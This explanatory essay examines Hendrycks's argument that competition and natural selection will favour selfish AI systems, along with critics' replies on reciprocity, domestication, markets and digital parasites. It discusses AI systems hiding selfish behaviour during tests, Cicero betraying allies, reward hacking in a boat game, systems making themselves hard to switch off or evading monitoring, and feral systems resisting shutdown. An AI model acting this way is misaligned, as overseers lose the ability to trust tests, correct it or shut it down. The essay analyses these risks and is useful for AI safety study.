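Hendrycks discusses direct and indirect reciprocity together, and says that people would have little to offer in either case. This argument is weaker for indirect reciprocity, because someone other than the recipient can repay the help. Nowak's example is that people give to charities that will never give to them. An AI system might treat powerless people well because customers, governments or other AI systems would otherwise refuse to deal with it.

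Whether reputation would protect people then depends on whose treatment affects it. Under the stern-judging norm, a player loses its good reputation for refusing to help someone good, but a community could apply the norm only to its own members. Many people, for example, would think badly of a neighbour for beating a dog, but few would for eating beef. If AI systems dealt mostly with one another and ignored how their partners treated people, they could cooperate reliably among themselves while people were, in Hendrycks's phrase, "left out in the cold". If AI systems still depended heavily on their reputation among people, it could protect even people who had nothing to trade.

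Copying could make an AI system's reputation more informative than a human's. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to behave alike, so a user who has a bad experience can warn all the others. This raises q, the chance that the next partner knows what to expect. It also gives a system more to gain by behaving badly only where nobody will find out, as the tactical deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model do.

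### Whether AI systems are kin

Hendrycks writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness". This reverses Hamilton's rule, which requires relatedness to be greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. If the reversed version were true, kin selection would work best between strangers, since any costly help has a ratio above zero. Hendrycks's conclusion does follow from the correct rule. If relatedness between people and AI systems is zero, kin selection cannot spread any costly help, however much good it does.

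He adds that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not like AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. This uses "related" in a different sense from kin selection theory, where, as Gardner explains, r is a statistical association between a trait in one individual and the same trait in its social partners, compared with the rest of the population. Genes that everybody carries contribute nothing to r. In this sense a person is no more related to a random stranger than to a cow, yet people treat strangers much better than cows. The difference must come from something other than kinship, such as reciprocity, law or conscience.

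Copies of an AI system can count as relatives under Hamilton's rule. Nowak notes that the theory covers any correlation between the traits of interacting individuals, so common ancestry isn't necessary. But identical copies do not always have high relatedness (r). Suppose that half the agents in a market are copies of one model and everyone meets partners at random. Half of a copy's partners are then copies of itself, but r is zero, because all the other agents meet copies just as often. If copies deal only with one another, r is 1, and any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses can spread. Copies that recognised one another could get the same result by choosing whom to help. Biologists call models in which cooperators identify each other by an arbitrary label "green beard" models.

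Relatedness also depends on the trait. Two agents may run on the same model with different system prompts, only one of which tells the agent to cooperate. The agents are almost identical, but they are not related with respect to the instruction to cooperate.

AI systems in general would probably not all be kin. Hendrycks expects them to be much closer kin to one another than to people, and therefore to favour each other. But copies of one company's model would not be kin to a rival company's model. If the two competed for the same customers or computers, selection would favour models that helped their own lineage against the other. Kin selection could therefore divide AI systems into rival families, and people might be able to play one off against another.

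The families might not stay distinct because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, developers share improvements across lineages. If several companies copied the same cooperative trait from one another, their systems could become related with respect to that trait.

Relatedness can also be negative, which is worse than having no kinship. It means that an individual is less similar to its partner than to a random member of the population. Gardner notes that this discovery led to a theory of spite. If r is −0.2, a trait that lowers its bearer's fitness by 1 can spread by harming others, provided that it lowers their fitness by more than 5. This could apply to people, but only if their losses helped the AI systems that harmed them to spread, for example because people and the systems competed for the same jobs.

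Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks's claims about kinship and reciprocity with a single objection, that an animal can evolve to treat people well without either, as many dogs have. Breeders selected dogs for meekness, obedience and low aggression, and often killed or refused to breed the ones that attacked people. Dogs that were gentle with humans had more puppies because humans decided which dogs bred. AI systems that treat people well could spread in the same way if people decided which systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems instead copied themselves and competed for computing time and money without supervision.

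### Whether people belong to the group

According to Hendrycks, group selection would protect people only if groups that included them did better than groups of AI systems alone. He grants that people may add something at first, because varied groups tend to make better decisions than single experts. He expects this advantage to disappear once AI systems are better than people at every kind of thinking, and compares including people then to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which would not make it more accurate.

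According to the Price equation, selection between groups favours treating people well only if groups in which a larger share of AI systems do so grow faster. That growth may depend on something other than how much each member produces. A hospital whose AI systems treated patients well might grow because patients chose it, even if the patients contributed nothing to its work. But if groups grew by running more copies of their AI systems and sold mainly to other groups of the same kind, treating people well would not help them grow, and selection between groups would work against it if it slowed their growth.

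Whoever does the selecting can also decide who belongs to the group. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that selecting whole groups gives their members a shared fate, which rewards cooperation within the group and makes competition within it less rewarding. An employer who judged a team of people and AI systems by its joint results would include the people in the group, whereas judging each AI system separately would reward it for looking better than its human colleagues, whether or not the team benefited.

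People may be able to do some of the selection between groups themselves by moving. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* applies the Price equation to groups that grow because better payoffs attract members from elsewhere. If workers left firms where AI systems treated them badly, those firms would shrink and others would grow. This would have a strong effect only while firms needed workers.

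Hendrycks's other worry is that group selection makes competition between groups fiercer. Chimpanzees are often cooperative, even altruistic, within their own troop and vicious towards other troops, and he thinks AI systems are more likely to regard one another as their group. That is possible, but mathematically a group is only a set of individuals who tend to succeed or fail together. Companies and countries that contain both people and AI systems fit that definition at least as well as the set of all AI systems. Competition between them could still harm people, as wars do, but the people in each group would have AI systems on their side.

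If Gardner is right that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process, Hendrycks's objections on these two points also overlap. Both depend on whether cooperative AI systems mainly benefit others that carry the same cooperative trait. His claim that people would add nothing to a group of AI systems is a separate prediction about what people will be able to do, which evolutionary theory cannot settle.

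### Morality, and punishment by people

Hendrycks also asks whether more intelligent AI systems might be more moral. Peter Singer has argued that humans have gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to people of other nations and races. Hendrycks says such moral progress would protect people from AI systems only if reason can discover which moral claims are correct, the correct claims are good for humans, and AI systems that know them act on them.

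He doubts that anyone should rely on all three. A utilitarian AI, aiming for the greatest total pleasure, might conclude that humans use too much space and energy and that digital minds should replace them. A Kantian AI would not lie to people or kill them, but it might not care whether they flourished. John Rawls asked what society people would design if they did not know what position they would have in it, but humans who try this exercise rarely consider that they might be animals, such as cows. An AI system that knew the right thing to do might also not do it, as humans often don't. And selection will make moral behaviour rarer if it does the agent more harm than good, unless one of the mechanisms above supports it.

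Punishment is different, because people can take part in it without being as strong as an AI system. Boehm describes coalitions of individuals who could not beat the bully alone. Hendrycks proposes a similar coalition of AI systems and people. Like a human coalition, it would fail against an opponent more powerful than all its members together. It would also be disastrous if its AI members turned against the human ones.

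The cost of punishing would be a problem even without a dominant system. A company that withdrew a profitable AI system because it harmed outsiders would lose the income, while every other company and the public would share the benefit. A rival that kept a similar system running would gain customers. The company would be like the contributor who gives up 0.1 to punish while others give up nothing, except that its loss could put it out of business.

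## The argument that selection will favour selfish AI systems

Hendrycks expects competition to put many companies and governments in this position. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others.
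2. Competition between companies and between states largely determines which ones spread.
3. Systems with looser constraints do better in this competition than systems with stricter ones.
4. The most influential systems will therefore tend to be selfish.
5. If these systems are also more capable than people, people will lose control of them.

Step 4 is an inference from the first three steps and the claim that reciprocity and kinship would not extend to people. The other steps are empirical, so evidence could show that they are wrong.

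Step 1 is the least controversial, since developers already release many different models and base new ones on old ones. Hendrycks contrasts it with a scenario in which one careful laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that few others build their own. That laboratory's intentions would shape nearly every such system. He considers this highly improbable, partly because armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI.

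Step 2 is harder to test. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses OpenAI as an example. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but in 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise money. Some of its safety-focused employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided it had to sell products too. This history shows that competition changed how two companies funded their work, but it doesn't show how competition changed the behaviour of their models, which is the subject of step 3.

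To illustrate competition between states, Hendrycks imagines military leaders who expect a 10% chance of losing control if they give their weapons more autonomy, and certain defeat if only the enemy does so. They might accept the risk, even though losing control could be worse for everyone than losing the war.

### Why looser constraints might help

In Hendrycks's main example, companies give their agents similar goals but different limits. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law. A less careful one tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law", or lets it risk detection when the profit exceeds the fine. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. It may not do so often, but Hendrycks expects it to do better than the first.

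Suppose that each agent does 100 jobs and earns 10 on each. In two of the jobs it could earn an extra 50 by breaking the law, and its owner must pay 200 each time the authorities find out. The expected earnings are:

| Chance of detection | Agent that never breaks the law | Agent that always takes the extra 50 | Agent that takes it only when it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
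| 25% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 940 | 1,000 |

An agent that judges the odds correctly never earns less than the law-abiding agent, and sometimes earns more. But the table doesn't include what customers would pay for an agent they could trust. If they paid the law-abiding agent 11 per job instead of 10, it would earn 1,100, more than either of the others. Having more options helps an agent only if customers don't know about them or don't mind.

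The constraint must also reduce an agent's earnings. If companies copied agents in proportion to their earnings, a 6% advantage would take a less constrained agent from 1% of the population to half of it in about 80 rounds of copying. A 0.6% advantage would take almost ten times as long, and selection would not act against a constraint that had no effect on earnings.

For selection to favour the looser constraint, successors must also inherit it. A rival that copied the successful agent's underlying model but wrote its own instructions might leave out the words "don't get caught". A developer that discovered the lawbreaking could train the next version not to do it. Hendrycks, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, writes in his appendix that a trait evolves by natural selection only if it both causes some of the difference in how widely its bearers spread and is retained by later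 versions.

Variants with looser constraints exist. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that people have altered many open-weight models, which anyone can download, to disable their safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original variants of this kind on one model-sharing site, each repackaged 2.4 times on average. These counts show that such variants can spread, but not that removing the safeguards made the models fitter, because they include no comparison with unaltered models.

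### Systems that are hard to switch off

A system can also gain an advantage by being difficult to remove. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to deactivate with one that is tightly integrated into a company's daily operations. Suppose a company starts with 100 of each kind and every year retires 20% of the remaining easy-to-deactivate systems and 5% of the remaining integrated ones. After ten years it has 11 that are easy to deactivate and 60 that are integrated, although nobody intended to favour the integrated systems and no system planned this. A more capable system might deliberately make itself harder to remove, for example by persuading its operators that an off-switch makes it less reliable.

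However, companies often find a system hard to remove because it is useful. A payroll program that would take a year to replace benefits its owner every month. It is selfish in Hendrycks's sense only if the company would be better off without it. Companies also know they can get locked in, and may prefer to buy systems they can replace. Whether they do so often enough is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a payroll program and a power grid.

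### Has competition already eroded safety?

Hendrycks argues that for decades AI developers have given up safety for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than Deep Blue, but people cannot inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then picked up arithmetic and coding from text without anyone teaching them. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to prevent this.

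This is good evidence that developers will accept less transparency in return for better performance, but weaker evidence for step 3. AlphaZero succeeded because its method worked better, and the opacity came with that method. An opaque system need not be any more willing to break rules. Also, Deep Blue was safe largely because it could only play chess.

In a 2023 interview on the Future of Life Institute podcast, Hendrycks accepted that greater ability can make a system safer in some ways. For example, a household robot with common sense is less likely to put the cat in the oven. But a more capable system may also be better at hacking, and he thinks greater ability has made people less safe overall.

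He also said in the interview that he does not expect a complete race to the bottom. He expects safety to fall to the lowest level that companies can get away with, which depends on the product. Buyers demand extreme reliability from a self-driving car, but they accept chatbots and search engines that merely give reasonable answers. Developers also have reasons to fix embarrassing faults, such as racist remarks.

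Companies may sell unsafe products even when buyers expect safe ones. Ford developed the Pinto, a small car, in only 25 months and put the fuel tank where it could explode in a rear collision. Hendrycks says Ford did not want to spend $11 a car to make it safer. A jury found the company liable, but only after people had died.

### Would customers reward safe systems?

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model, as evolutionary biologists and economists do. Cowen wanted any such model to reflect that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, and that most people don't want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include the contracts people can offer AI systems to reward good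 results, as employers do with staff whose work they cannot watch.

Paying for results does not answer Hendrycks's worry. It gives an agent a reason to work hard, but also a reason to use any method that its employer cannot see. An agent that follows the rule "don't get caught" would do well under such a contract. To prevent this, the employer would have to observe the agent's methods as well as its results.

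Cowen's first point is stronger. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that even a ruthless market may favour docile and obedient systems, because buyers want them. But a system can please people without serving them well. Boudry (2026) says in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* that designers have selected for friendliness and obedience, and even for obsequiousness in the case of ChatGPT. Hendrycks had warned about this trait. If users reward answers that match their own mistaken beliefs, a system can spread just by appearing useful.

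*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents the kind of model that Cowen asked for. In it, developers make either safe or unsafe AI systems, and users decide whether to adopt a system and how often to check it. Successful strategies spread by imitation in both groups. Safe systems cost developers more to make, users bear a cost for checking, and developers of unsafe systems pay a penalty.

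Suppose that a developer earns 4 in each round in which a user adopts its system, that safety costs 1 a round, and that each relationship can last ten rounds. A user who checks an unsafe system leaves after the first round. The developer's average earnings per round are then:

| Users | Safe developer | Unsafe developer, penalty 0.5 | Unsafe developer, penalty 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopt without checking | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
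| All adopt and check | 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| None adopt | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is the smaller one and every user adopts, safe developers do better than unsafe ones only when more than 16% of users check. But once every developer is safe, checking lowers users' payoffs and gives them information they don't need, so users who never check spread. Unsafe developers can then return, much as defectors can invade a population of tit-for-tat players after unconditional cooperators have spread by random drift.

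With the larger penalty, safe developers earn more from anyone who adopts. They can still fail if too few people adopt, because they pay for safety even when they have no customers. If nobody checks, more than two thirds of users must adopt before safe developers do better than unsafe ones. If all adopters check, 27% is enough, because unsafe developers lose their customers after one round.

Bashir and colleagues found three possible long-run outcomes: users reject AI systems while developers make unsafe ones, users widely adopt unsafe systems, or users widely adopt safe ones. The last occurs when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking costs little enough that users still do it occasionally. Their formal model can therefore produce Hendrycks's conclusion or its opposite, depending on the penalty and the cost of checking.

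Competition can increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider that sells access to a language model and several firms that use it in competing products. An accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, adds to the firm's costs. If two firms sell moderately similar services and one cuts its costs by a fifth by preventing accidents, its profit can rise by 60% while its rival's falls by 13%. The firm ignores its rival's loss, so it spends more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

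The provider may spend too little on safety, because the firms that use its AI model keep part of the benefit of making it safer. Tsoy's model also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that accidents hurt the firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why many harms do not. For example, someone whose face appears in a faked intimate image suffers even though they never bought the AI system that made it. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on outsiders, appear late or are hard to trace. A selfish system in Hendrycks's sense could please all its customers while doing this kind of harm.

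Models of races between developers also give mixed results. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken developers' incentive to be safe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that would both suffer from a disaster. The firms could race indefinitely when the risk was low but not when it was high, and a slower pace was harder to sustain if they could hide their capabilities. Companies therefore have some reason to slow down when they would share the damage and can see the danger.

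There is less direct evidence about real markets. The 2026 safety report warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as an open question how scandals and users' decisions to adopt AI change developers' incentives.

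In the 2023 interview, Hendrycks estimated that the world spent about $50 million a year on AI safety, compared with many billions on making AI more capable. He wrote in TIME that there were few market incentives for safety research and that governments should pay for it. Research spending shows how developers have set their priorities, but it is weak evidence of what customers want. Evidence that safer models lost customers because they were safer would support step 3 much more directly.

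### Selfishness that tests miss

Customers and regulators can reward good behaviour only if they can recognise it, and Hendrycks doubts that tests would always let them do so. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during official emissions tests, so its cars passed but polluted more on the road. Cicero, an AI agent that Meta trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, would cooperate with a human player and later betray them. A more capable system might learn to recognise a test and hide its selfish behaviour until the test was over.

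Punishment may teach a selfish AI system when to restrain itself without removing the underlying tendency, as with Boehm's human bullies. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are openly selfish and 10 are selfish only when nobody is watching. The test catches 48 of the openly selfish systems and none of the other 10. The number of selfish systems falls from 60 to 12, but 10 of those 12 are the kind that tests cannot find.

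Hendrycks concludes that the deceptive trait will tend to become more common. In the example, it does so only relative to open selfishness. Hidden selfishness made up 1% of all systems before the test and still makes up about 1% afterwards. To spread at the expense of well-behaved systems, the deceptive ones must also gain something when nobody is watching, for example by cheating on a job and reporting a better result. Hiding protects a selfish trait, but the explanation for its spread still has to come from step 3.

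Developers can also put copies of one system through thousands of staged situations, which human societies cannot do with their members. A single lapse can reveal a tendency that all the copies share. This testing would help less if the system could tell a staged situation from a real one.

Even a reliable lie detector might not expose a dangerous AI system. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more convincingly, and Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An AI system that sincerely believed its harmful plan was safe would pass the test. An adaptive system might also become selfish only after its release, when it gained more power and found that selfish behaviour worked.

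### Fitness convergence

None of the AI systems described so far needs to want to spread. Hendrycks also considers systems that can edit their own goals, and imagines that some would come to value only their own propagation. He expects these to outcompete systems that also cared about beauty, pleasure or people, which would sometimes give up a chance to spread for the sake of those other values. The goals of the surviving systems would converge on fitness, which he calls fitness convergence.

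An agent that cares about people has a good reason not to make this change, because it would then stop caring about them. But selection could still favour the few agents that did make it.

A stronger objection is that other values reduce a system's fitness only if they change what it does. A system that served its users well because it cared about them could spread as fast as one that served them only in order to spread, like the sincerely caring parents in Sober's argument. The caring system might spread faster, since people would have reason to switch off a system once they learned that it cared only about spreading. Fitness convergence is therefore most plausible where systems can hide their goals or people no longer choose which systems to keep.

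Selection might also be slow. If caring about people put a system at a 1% disadvantage in each round of copying, systems that did not care would need about 460 rounds to grow from 1% of the population to half. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so 460 rounds could pass within hours. However, new goals cannot affect how widely a system spreads until the system has acted on them and customers or competitors have responded. Finding out which version customers prefer can take months.

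### One flawed system or many competing ones

Many accounts of AI risk concern a single system with a badly specified goal. In one experiment that Hendrycks describes, an AI agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. In a well-known thought experiment, a very powerful system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible tries to take over the world. Hendrycks's account differs in several ways:

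| | One system with a bad goal | Competing systems under selection |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems matter | The one in the leading laboratory | Many, throughout society |
| Source of the danger | A flaw in training | Competition that favours selfish behaviour |
| Intent | The system intends to disempower people | The systems may intend nothing |
| How people lose control | Suddenly | Gradually, as they hand over more decisions |

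Hendrycks thinks a paperclip maximiser would do badly in a world of competing AI systems, because its rivals would not waste resources on making paperclips. His account also implies that making one system safe is not enough, because another developer can build a less scrupulous one. In the podcast interview he said that the two accounts complement each other and that people should worry about both kinds of risk.

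He claims that his account has an advantage over earlier ones because they rely on a particular failure in training, whereas the Lewontin conditions for natural selection clearly apply to AI. His lecture slides therefore describe the risk as "a question of degree". But he also points out that languages, car designs and musical genres meet the same conditions without posing a comparable danger, because they are not agents or cannot exist without people, so meeting the conditions does not by itself make something dangerous.

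According to Hendrycks, how strongly selection shapes AI systems depends on how fast they adapt, how much they vary and how intensely they compete. These factors determine how quickly selection acts, but not which traits it favours. If customers reliably preferred safe systems and could identify them, more intense competition would make safe systems spread faster. So steps 1 and 2 could both be true, and selection could be very strong, without producing selfish systems.

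Step 5 also requires more than selfishness in the technical sense. Hendrycks notes that computer processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a system that thought at that speed would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person has. Teams of people and computers once played better chess than computers alone, but the advantage did not last. If people handed over a complicated economy to AI systems, they might keep formal authority but still have to ask those systems what to do.

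These are good reasons to fear capable systems that deceive people or resist correction. But Hendrycks also uses "selfish" for a chatbot that is funnier than its user's friends and for software that takes over a clerk's job. Such systems could become very common without making deceptive or uncontrollable ones more common, because their customers have strong reasons to reject systems they can't trust or control.

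## Who decides which AI systems are copied

Customers' reasons for rejecting a system matter only if customers, or people acting for them, decide which systems spread. The Lewontin conditions, from which Hendrycks concludes that natural selection applies to AI, leave this open. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set them out in 1970:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Inheritance: new individuals resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
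3. Differences in fitness: individuals with some traits leave more copies than individuals with others.

Hendrycks calls the second condition retention because it doesn't require reproduction. People pass on ideas by imitation, without genes. Similarly, an AI model that a company trains from scratch inherits a great deal if the company reuses its earlier designs, data and training methods.

AI meets the conditions at several levels:

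| | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | Developers release models that differ in size and ability | New versions build on earlier ones | Customers use some models far more than others |
| Fine-tuned copies (models that someone has trained further) | People train the same model on different examples | A copy keeps most of what the original learned | Some copies attract many downloads and others few |
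| System prompts | Users change the wording | Other users copy the text | People reuse the prompts that work |
| Agent templates | Builders combine different models, tools and limits | New templates start from old ones | Companies adopt some templates and ignore others |

Selection among prompts and selection among models can have different results. A user who switches to a rival's model may keep a system prompt that worked well, so the prompt survives while the old model loses a user. An instruction such as "don't get caught breaking the law" could therefore spread even if the model it was first given to fell out of use.

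The breeding that made many dogs gentle with people also meets all three conditions. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders choose which dogs will have puppies. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with selection by breeders, and Hendrycks cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that the difference between artificial and natural selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

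Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference between selective breeding and blind natural selection matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. They accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. They say he uses a minimal definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, to show that it applies to AI, and then expects the selfishness that blind selection produces in the wild. This criticism is fair when Hendrycks argues from lions and liver flukes, but it doesn't answer his example of agents with looser constraints, which gives a reason why people might choose the less scrupulous system.

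### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats natural selection as a matter of degree. It places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how accurately individuals are copied, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Animals that vary slightly and pass their traits to their offspring are a paradigm case. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply at different rates but do not mutate.

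Boudry and Friederich use this framework to compare AI with living things:

| | Typical animal population | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Can be almost perfect |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Descent | Offspring inherit from their parents | Developers also borrow from rivals and from much older systems |
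| Direction | Nobody plans the changes or the selection | Developers plan both, with imperfect understanding |

Copying has to be accurate for natural selection to work, but not perfect. After a cell corrects its mistakes in copying DNA, typically at most one error remains in every ten billion base pairs, the units in which DNA carries information. That is less than one error per copy of a genome of three billion pairs. Computers can copy even more accurately. *Self-Replicating Language Models (2026)* notes that a lineage that copies itself perfectly no longer evolves. If AI systems are copied perfectly, new variants must come from somewhere else, such as the people or programs that redesign them.

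Large changes also weaken the comparison with animals. An animal that differs slightly from its parents is usually about as fit as they are, so a population can improve in small steps. Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that nearly all possible computer programs would crash or loop forever, so random changes to a program seldom produce anything useful. Engineers can skip the useless designs because they have some idea of what a change will do.

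AI development is therefore less Darwinian than animal evolution in several ways, but most of them give no reason to expect kinder systems. Sharing traits between lineages can spread a harmful trait faster. Bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from quite different bacteria. *The evolution of AI*, a summary on the website Open Forum, describes the worry that an AI system could similarly find and add code that helped it survive. Selfishness is affected by whether evolution is directed, and Boudry and Friederich consider directed selection more important than directed variation. Plant breeders have irradiated seeds to cause random mutations, but they still decided which plants to keep.

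### Domestication and going feral

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. By this test, GPT models are domesticated, because OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself. A population goes feral when it escapes this control and reproduces on its own. House cats are an intermediate case, because most of them choose their own mates.

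A domesticated system need not be safe, because domestication means only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI weapons for how many enemies they killed.

Breeders may also get something they did not want, because they don't understand what they are breeding. Developers often can't explain how their AI systems work internally, but Boudry and Friederich observe that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some potato varieties became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Such accidents made breeding risky, but the selection wasn't blind, because farmers could stop growing the poisonous potatoes.

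Competition between the breeders does not by itself make selection blind either. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer while companies and states competed to build it. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate, because a reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail and a general-purpose AI system has many. Aviation also favours their argument because a crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas harm from AI may be hidden or fall on outsiders.

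Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear of feral systems. They expect that many generations of competition would make such systems seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to build more robots like themselves.

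They add that systems outside human control might still not evolve blindly, because intelligent systems could plan their own successors. But if an AI system chose the successors, people would be safe only if its goals included their safety.

### Breeders, ecosystems and digital parasites

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They consider AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use could themselves evolve. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple replicators.

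The best-known evidence comes from Tierra, a virtual world that the ecologist Tom Ray created, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Copying errors introduced variation. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was for rapid copying, so the programs became shorter and shorter, because a short program takes less time to copy. Some then began to run other programs' copying code instead of carrying their own.

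Suppose a program has 80 instructions, of which 35 do the copying. A parasite that leaves out those 35 and uses a neighbour's has only 45 to copy, so it can produce 16 copies in the time its neighbour takes to produce 9. A population of parasites alone could not reproduce, because each depends on a neighbour, much as yeast cells that make no enzyme depend on the sugar that other cells release.

*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how programs in Tierra then evolved defences against parasites, and how other programs, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. Some programs later cooperated. No one had designed any of these behaviours.

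Parasites have appeared in other digital worlds too. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started with a hand-designed replicator that copied others with a small chance of error. Short parasites arose almost immediately and spread because they took less time to copy. The replicators also became shorter and evolved a way to slow copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage. Parasites in such models would drive the whole population to extinction unless something, such as spatial structure, kept some replicators apart from them.

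These experiments show that selfish behaviour needs neither intelligence nor intent when copying speed alone determines fitness. They are weaker evidence about commercial AI, because nobody would buy a program that only copied itself quickly. *Evolvable AI* relies on them for ecosystem scenarios, and its critics do not dispute that part. The disagreement is over whether people still choose which AI systems are copied, as a breeder chooses which animals reproduce, and whether they can continue to do so.

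### Whether breeding for ability undermines control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that comparing AI with livestock gives false reassurance. Farmers selected for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect their ability to control the animals, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, warns that this will make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, whereas breeding has made animals easier to control.

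The argument depends on a correlated trait, which changes under selection because it is tied to another trait that people are selecting. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an agent, 50 strong at coding and 50 weak. Ten of the strong versions and five of the weak ones sometimes evade monitoring. If the developer copies only the strong versions, the share that evades monitoring rises from 15% to 20%, although nobody wanted it to. If only two of the 15 evaders had been strong at coding, the same choice would have reduced the share to 4%. Selecting for ability therefore reduces control only if more able systems are also less controllable, and developers can measure whether they are.

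In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and the computers now far outplay any human but are no harder to control. He argues that a drive to survive or dominate would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess is a poor comparison for an agent that writes software, because finding faults in code might help a program get out of a computer, and playing chess doesn't. But Boudry is right that the ability to escape is different from a tendency to escape. *Evolvable AI* needs evidence that the tendency increases along with the ability.

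In July 2026 PNAS published a short letter by Boudry and *Reply to Boudry*, a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The response adds that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, but customers who use it 100 million times would see about 100 failures.

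In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is a risk but says that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by their behavior for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison understates the problem. A dangerous dog harms the people near it, and its owner can see what happened. But a fault in an AI model is present in every copy, and the model may be running in many places by the time the fault appears.

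### Many choosers, and selection after release

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object in their PNAS paper that Boudry's picture assumes a central breeder. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all help determine which versions spread. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry quotes and answers this objection.

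Boudry replies that most breeding was also uncoordinated. Thousands of medieval farmers produced new crop varieties without a common plan, often without realising that they were selecting. The varieties diverged because the farmers wanted different things. He therefore thinks that having many choosers makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on a single selfish type.

That follows only if the choosers want different things. Hobbyists may want their models to write in different styles, while nearly all of them want a model that is cheap and seldom refuses. Selection would then produce models that vary in style but seldom refuse, and refusal is the trait that matters for safety. With many choosers, no single one can stop a dangerous system from being copied, just as a farmer who stops growing a dangerous crop does not stop the others.

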